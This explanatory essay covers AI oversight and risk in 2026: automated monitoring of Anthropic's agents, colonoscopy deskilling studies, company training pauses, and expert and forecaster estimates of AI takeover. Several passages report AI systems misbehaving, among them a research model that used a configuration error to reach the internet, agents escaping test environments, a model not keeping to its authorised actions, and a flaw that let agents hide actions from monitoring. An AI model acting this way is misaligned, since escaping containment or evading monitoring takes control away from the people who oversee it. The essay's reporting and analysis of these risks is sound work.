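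Decisions inside Anthropic come closer to that stage. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another program reviewed what the agents had done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person. A person still decides what to do about those 50, but software chooses them, which Moon and Boudreaux would call agenda control. No team of people could read 100,000 transcripts a week, so the realistic alternatives are better software, fewer agents or less checking.

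### Who could still do it unaided

The most direct test of dependence is to take the machine away. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this with colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which AI can mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

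The study, which appeared in August 2025, was not randomised, and the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the doctors' worse performance, but many people took the study as proof that AI makes doctors worse.

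A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 examinations. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the levels in the two countries are not strictly comparable.

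| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse than before they had used AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent, so the trial only just rules out a fall as large as the Polish one. It had only six experienced doctors, each of whom did at most a few hundred examinations with AI. Nobody can know yet whether people lose this skill after ten years of using AI.

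### Who can stop it

In 2026 AI companies showed that they can pause some of their work, at least briefly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In August, after finding its own models in other organisations' systems, Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

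In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally with tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI used agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws, got out of their test environments and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and now bars its frontier models from the internet during training, according to NDTV.

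The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. AISI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company continued developing the series.

These were real pauses that required sacrifices, but OpenAI decided when each one began, how long it lasted and when it was safe enough to resume. Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found at OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified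 this.

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, and under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone may just hand the market to a less careful one. Six months later Anthropic paused some of its training, which suggests that dropping the pledge mattered less than critics feared. But this was a mild test, because the pause delayed only part of its training by a few weeks. The pledge was meant for a case in which stopping would make the company fall behind its competitors.

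In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The companies kept competing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited ranking, although OpenAI was offering its most capable hacking model only to approved security customers.

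### What people could take back

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive said quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The company could still give the work back to people because plenty of them knew how to answer customers' questions and it could afford to pay them.

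Most adoption figures don't show whether a firm could, like Klarna, reverse its use of AI. A company whose AI writes 80 per cent of its code might need a week to return to writing it by hand, or might be unable to do so at all. That depends on whether its engineers still understand the software and whether the company could survive the delay while its rivals carried on.

Surveys about losing access to AI are a little more useful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), 78 per cent of small businesses that use AI said limiting their access would slow their growth. The Chamber lobbies against regulation, and the firms would probably say the same about other technology they use, such as phones. Still, a government that wanted to restrict AI would face these complaints, and they would grow as firms came to depend on it.

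Winner proposed that people disconnect a technology to find out what they depend on. The closest anyone has come so far is probably the 11 days when OpenAI did without its best models internally. How much the company's research slowed would be a better measure of its dependence than the share of its code written by AI. Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to run such tests regularly, which would be less disruptive than waiting for an emergency.

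The colonoscopy studies provide direct but mixed evidence on whether people could take work back from machines. The Stanford figures are about jobs, but they may matter more in the long run. Today's reviewers at Anthropic can check Claude's code because they spent years writing their own. If firms hire fewer beginners for a decade, there will be fewer experienced reviewers to hire in 2036.

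## What experts and forecasters believe

Few people can judge for themselves whether training makes agents seek power, or whether anyone will still be able to check their code in 2036, so most have to rely on what better-informed people expect. Those people usually answer in percentages, which range from a tiny fraction of 1% to 70% or more. The range is wide partly because they are answering different questions.

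### What a percentage means here

Nobody can check a 10 per cent chance of a robot takeover against a track record, because a takeover has never happened and a permanent one could happen only once. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten of the days when she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain. The takeover figure is a measure of how strongly someone expects a takeover, and it depends on what they count as one, how many years the estimate covers and what they assume governments will do.

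Christiano's figures from autumn 2026 differ in all these ways. He wrote the first in September and gave the others in his opening Hinton lecture in November, printed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and in his interview with Patel a week later.

| When | What might happen | Within | On what assumption | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
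| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | The same | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November, lecture | Takeover | No period given | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November, interview | Takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
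| November, interview | Takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly more than 10% |
| November, interview | Superintelligence | One year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

The coin-flip estimate applies only if developers go as fast as they can. An overall estimate also has to allow for the chance that they don't, so somebody could accept the coin flip and still give a much lower overall figure. As an invented example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that developers race, with a 50 per cent risk of takeover, and a four-in-five chance that they are more careful, with a 5 per cent risk. The overall risk is then 14 per cent.

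Press accounts often leave out the condition. Head Topics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* reports a coin-flip chance of takeover "within three years", a period Christiano had used in a different sentence. The headline on Constantin's article, which puts the risk next year at about 10 per cent, is closer to what he said but still firmer. His September figure of 4 per cent was already nearer to 10 than to 1 by ratio, since the dividing line is about 3.2 per cent.

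He has probably become more worried since then. Infobae reports that in two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two-thirds. But if a takeover within the year depended on that acceleration and nothing else had changed, the 4 per cent estimate would rise only to a little over 5 per cent.

The two September figures are compatible only if Christiano thinks the second and third years are riskier than the first, at roughly 6 per cent each. A steady risk of 4 per cent a year would come to 11.5 per cent over three years.

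### Asking the researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, among other things, how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

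| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer these questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5 per cent instead, the median would have been below 10 per cent.

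The three versions of the question also show how unstable the answers are. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another group how likely it was that human *inability to control* future AI would cause the same disasters. This is only one way AI could cause them, so the probability should have been no higher than for the broader question. Yet the median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. Tversky and Kahneman found the same kind of mistake among forecasters, who gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than to a break in relations alone.

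*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports yet another result from a third wording, which asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. They gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5 per cent and an average of 9 per cent. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the average, though this question also assumed that such machines would exist.

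Nine in ten of the researchers invited to the latest round did not answer, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That makes bias from factors such as country and seniority less likely, but those who replied may still have held different opinions from those who didn't. AI Impacts also thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Results can depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at the Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken, although the question asked about unimpeded AI development.

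*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The models' agreement with the researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about these surveys, so their answers are not very independent of human views.

### Takeover is not the main worry

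The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who worries that software will seize the electricity grid and one who worries that people will lose their bargaining power over fifty years could both answer 20 per cent. The answers therefore can't show how likely researchers think a takeover is, as distinct from gradual disempowerment.

Surveys that list dangers separately give a better idea of what researchers worry about. In the latest AI Impacts round, 83 per cent considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. About 70 per cent felt the same about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. Fewer, 46 per cent, were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the danger on this list closest to a robot takeover.

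*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025. Of the 24 risks they rated, they expected the concentration of power to be among the five that would cause the most severe harm within five years. They also put the chance of a catastrophe in those five years above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. But "catastrophe" included any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars, so a severe enough computer failure could count even if nobody died and humans stayed in control.

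All those answers predate the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and most again thought the main dangers lay in how people would use AI. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent nevertheless found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The sample is too small to show whether the summer's incidents had changed researchers' views.

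### Forecasters against specialists

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting how it will affect the world. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out what happens when these researchers argue with proven forecasters. Of the 169 participants, 89 were *superforecasters*, who had excellent records in earlier contests to predict events such as elections and wars. Most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate.

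Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their answers. They could win prizes for arguments that others found persuasive. Months of argument barely brought the AI specialists and the superforecasters closer together. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

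The institute then arranged a longer discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, and again neither group moved much. They agreed far more about the distant future. The worried group gave about a 40 per cent chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave about 30 per cent. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether machines could displace people was therefore about timing.

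Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a good reason to put less trust in sceptical forecasts that depend on slow progress. But people who did well on the short-term questions did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so we can't use their records to tell which side is right about that risk.

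### Autumn 2026

The argument became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from existing models low. He worried about superintelligent systems, for which he said researchers had no plan.

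Other current and former staff at the AI companies gave similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50 per cent, with no time span. It also cites a reported estimate of 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Williams might give a much lower figure than Irving if he expected governments to act.

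Hinton thinks people could lose control of AI within a year, but he also told the audience at Christiano's second lecture that they could still avoid the danger if they took the warning seriously. In 2024 he explained that he privately thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but usually said 10 to 20 per cent because other people he knew thought it was lower. Taking other people's views into account is sensible, but experts who all adjust towards one another will seem to agree more than their own reasoning supports.

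In New Scientist, Matthew Sparkes interviewed two people who doubt the warnings. Mhairi Aitken, who used to work at the Alan Turing Institute and co-founded the non-profit Our AI Collective, told him that people should look at the facts rather than the reputations of those making predictions. She sees no evidence that AI has escaped human control or is about to. Like Salvaggio, she blames the break-ins on the companies' lack of safeguards. She also argues that if superintelligence were near, there would be signs of it by now. Christiano thinks there are signs, such as AI's sudden success in mathematics.

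Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told Sparkes that the level of risk had not fundamentally changed and that people project human fears onto software that sounds human. He still considers the risk real but limited, and worth planning for whether it arrives soon or in many years.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. But in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he argued that unreliable AI used by millions of people was dangerous even if it never became very intelligent.

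### Who gains from a warning

Aitken thinks stories about superintelligence help AI companies by creating excitement and bringing in investment, and that calling for a slowdown makes a company look responsible, so new laws seem less necessary. Rogoyski suggests that companies also want an official slowdown because they are spending more than they can sustain, and it would let them save money without losing ground to rivals.

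The first part of this charge is plausible, since a company that claims to be building the most powerful technology in history is also advertising it. The part about laws fits the evidence less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for regulation, though they may prefer rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet. The charge is weakest against people who gave something up, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon, who gave up his job. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt" and said senior people sounded more frightened in private than in the press.

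Some people who warn about AI tell their audience to question their motives. Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on the series. In one, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be wary because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. This can make concern seem more common than it is, even if everyone is sincere, because people who think AI is harmless rarely choose to work on making it safe. Safety organisations also raise money more easily when the danger seems urgent. Infobae reports that the technology site Gizmodo made this point but thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

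People who dismiss the risk have interests too. Companies have more often made money by denying a danger, as tobacco companies did for decades, than by announcing one. An AI company avoids expensive tests and delays if it persuades legislators that takeover is science fiction. LeCun has co-founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Soares and Narayanan have written books on opposite sides of the AI debate.

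A person's financial interest in a claim matters more when others have no evidence to inspect, as when a forecaster gives only a percentage. The best evidence about the July attack comes from transcripts that METR read, and their contents don't depend on who is raising money.

### What the disagreement leaves standing

Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that AI researchers can't agree on anything. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Any average of answers this far apart is a weak estimate of the risk. The researchers know how to train models, but a takeover would also depend on armies, governments and supply chains. Superforecasters have shown their skill mainly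 on questions that were resolved within a year or two.

But the same survey slightly contradicts Hanania, because about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or more. That is strong evidence against the claim that only cranks or salespeople worry about AI, but weaker evidence that these researchers think about the danger much. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent when surveyed and hardly consider it otherwise.

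One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to make the chance far smaller. That argument works for cheap precautions, such as letting outside auditors read test transcripts, but less well for expensive ones. A government that believed Williams's estimate of 70 per cent would have reason to close data centres immediately, while one that believed the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent might reasonably worry more about the next pandemic. In the latest survey, 34 per cent of researchers wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years and another 34 per cent wanted it to develop faster.
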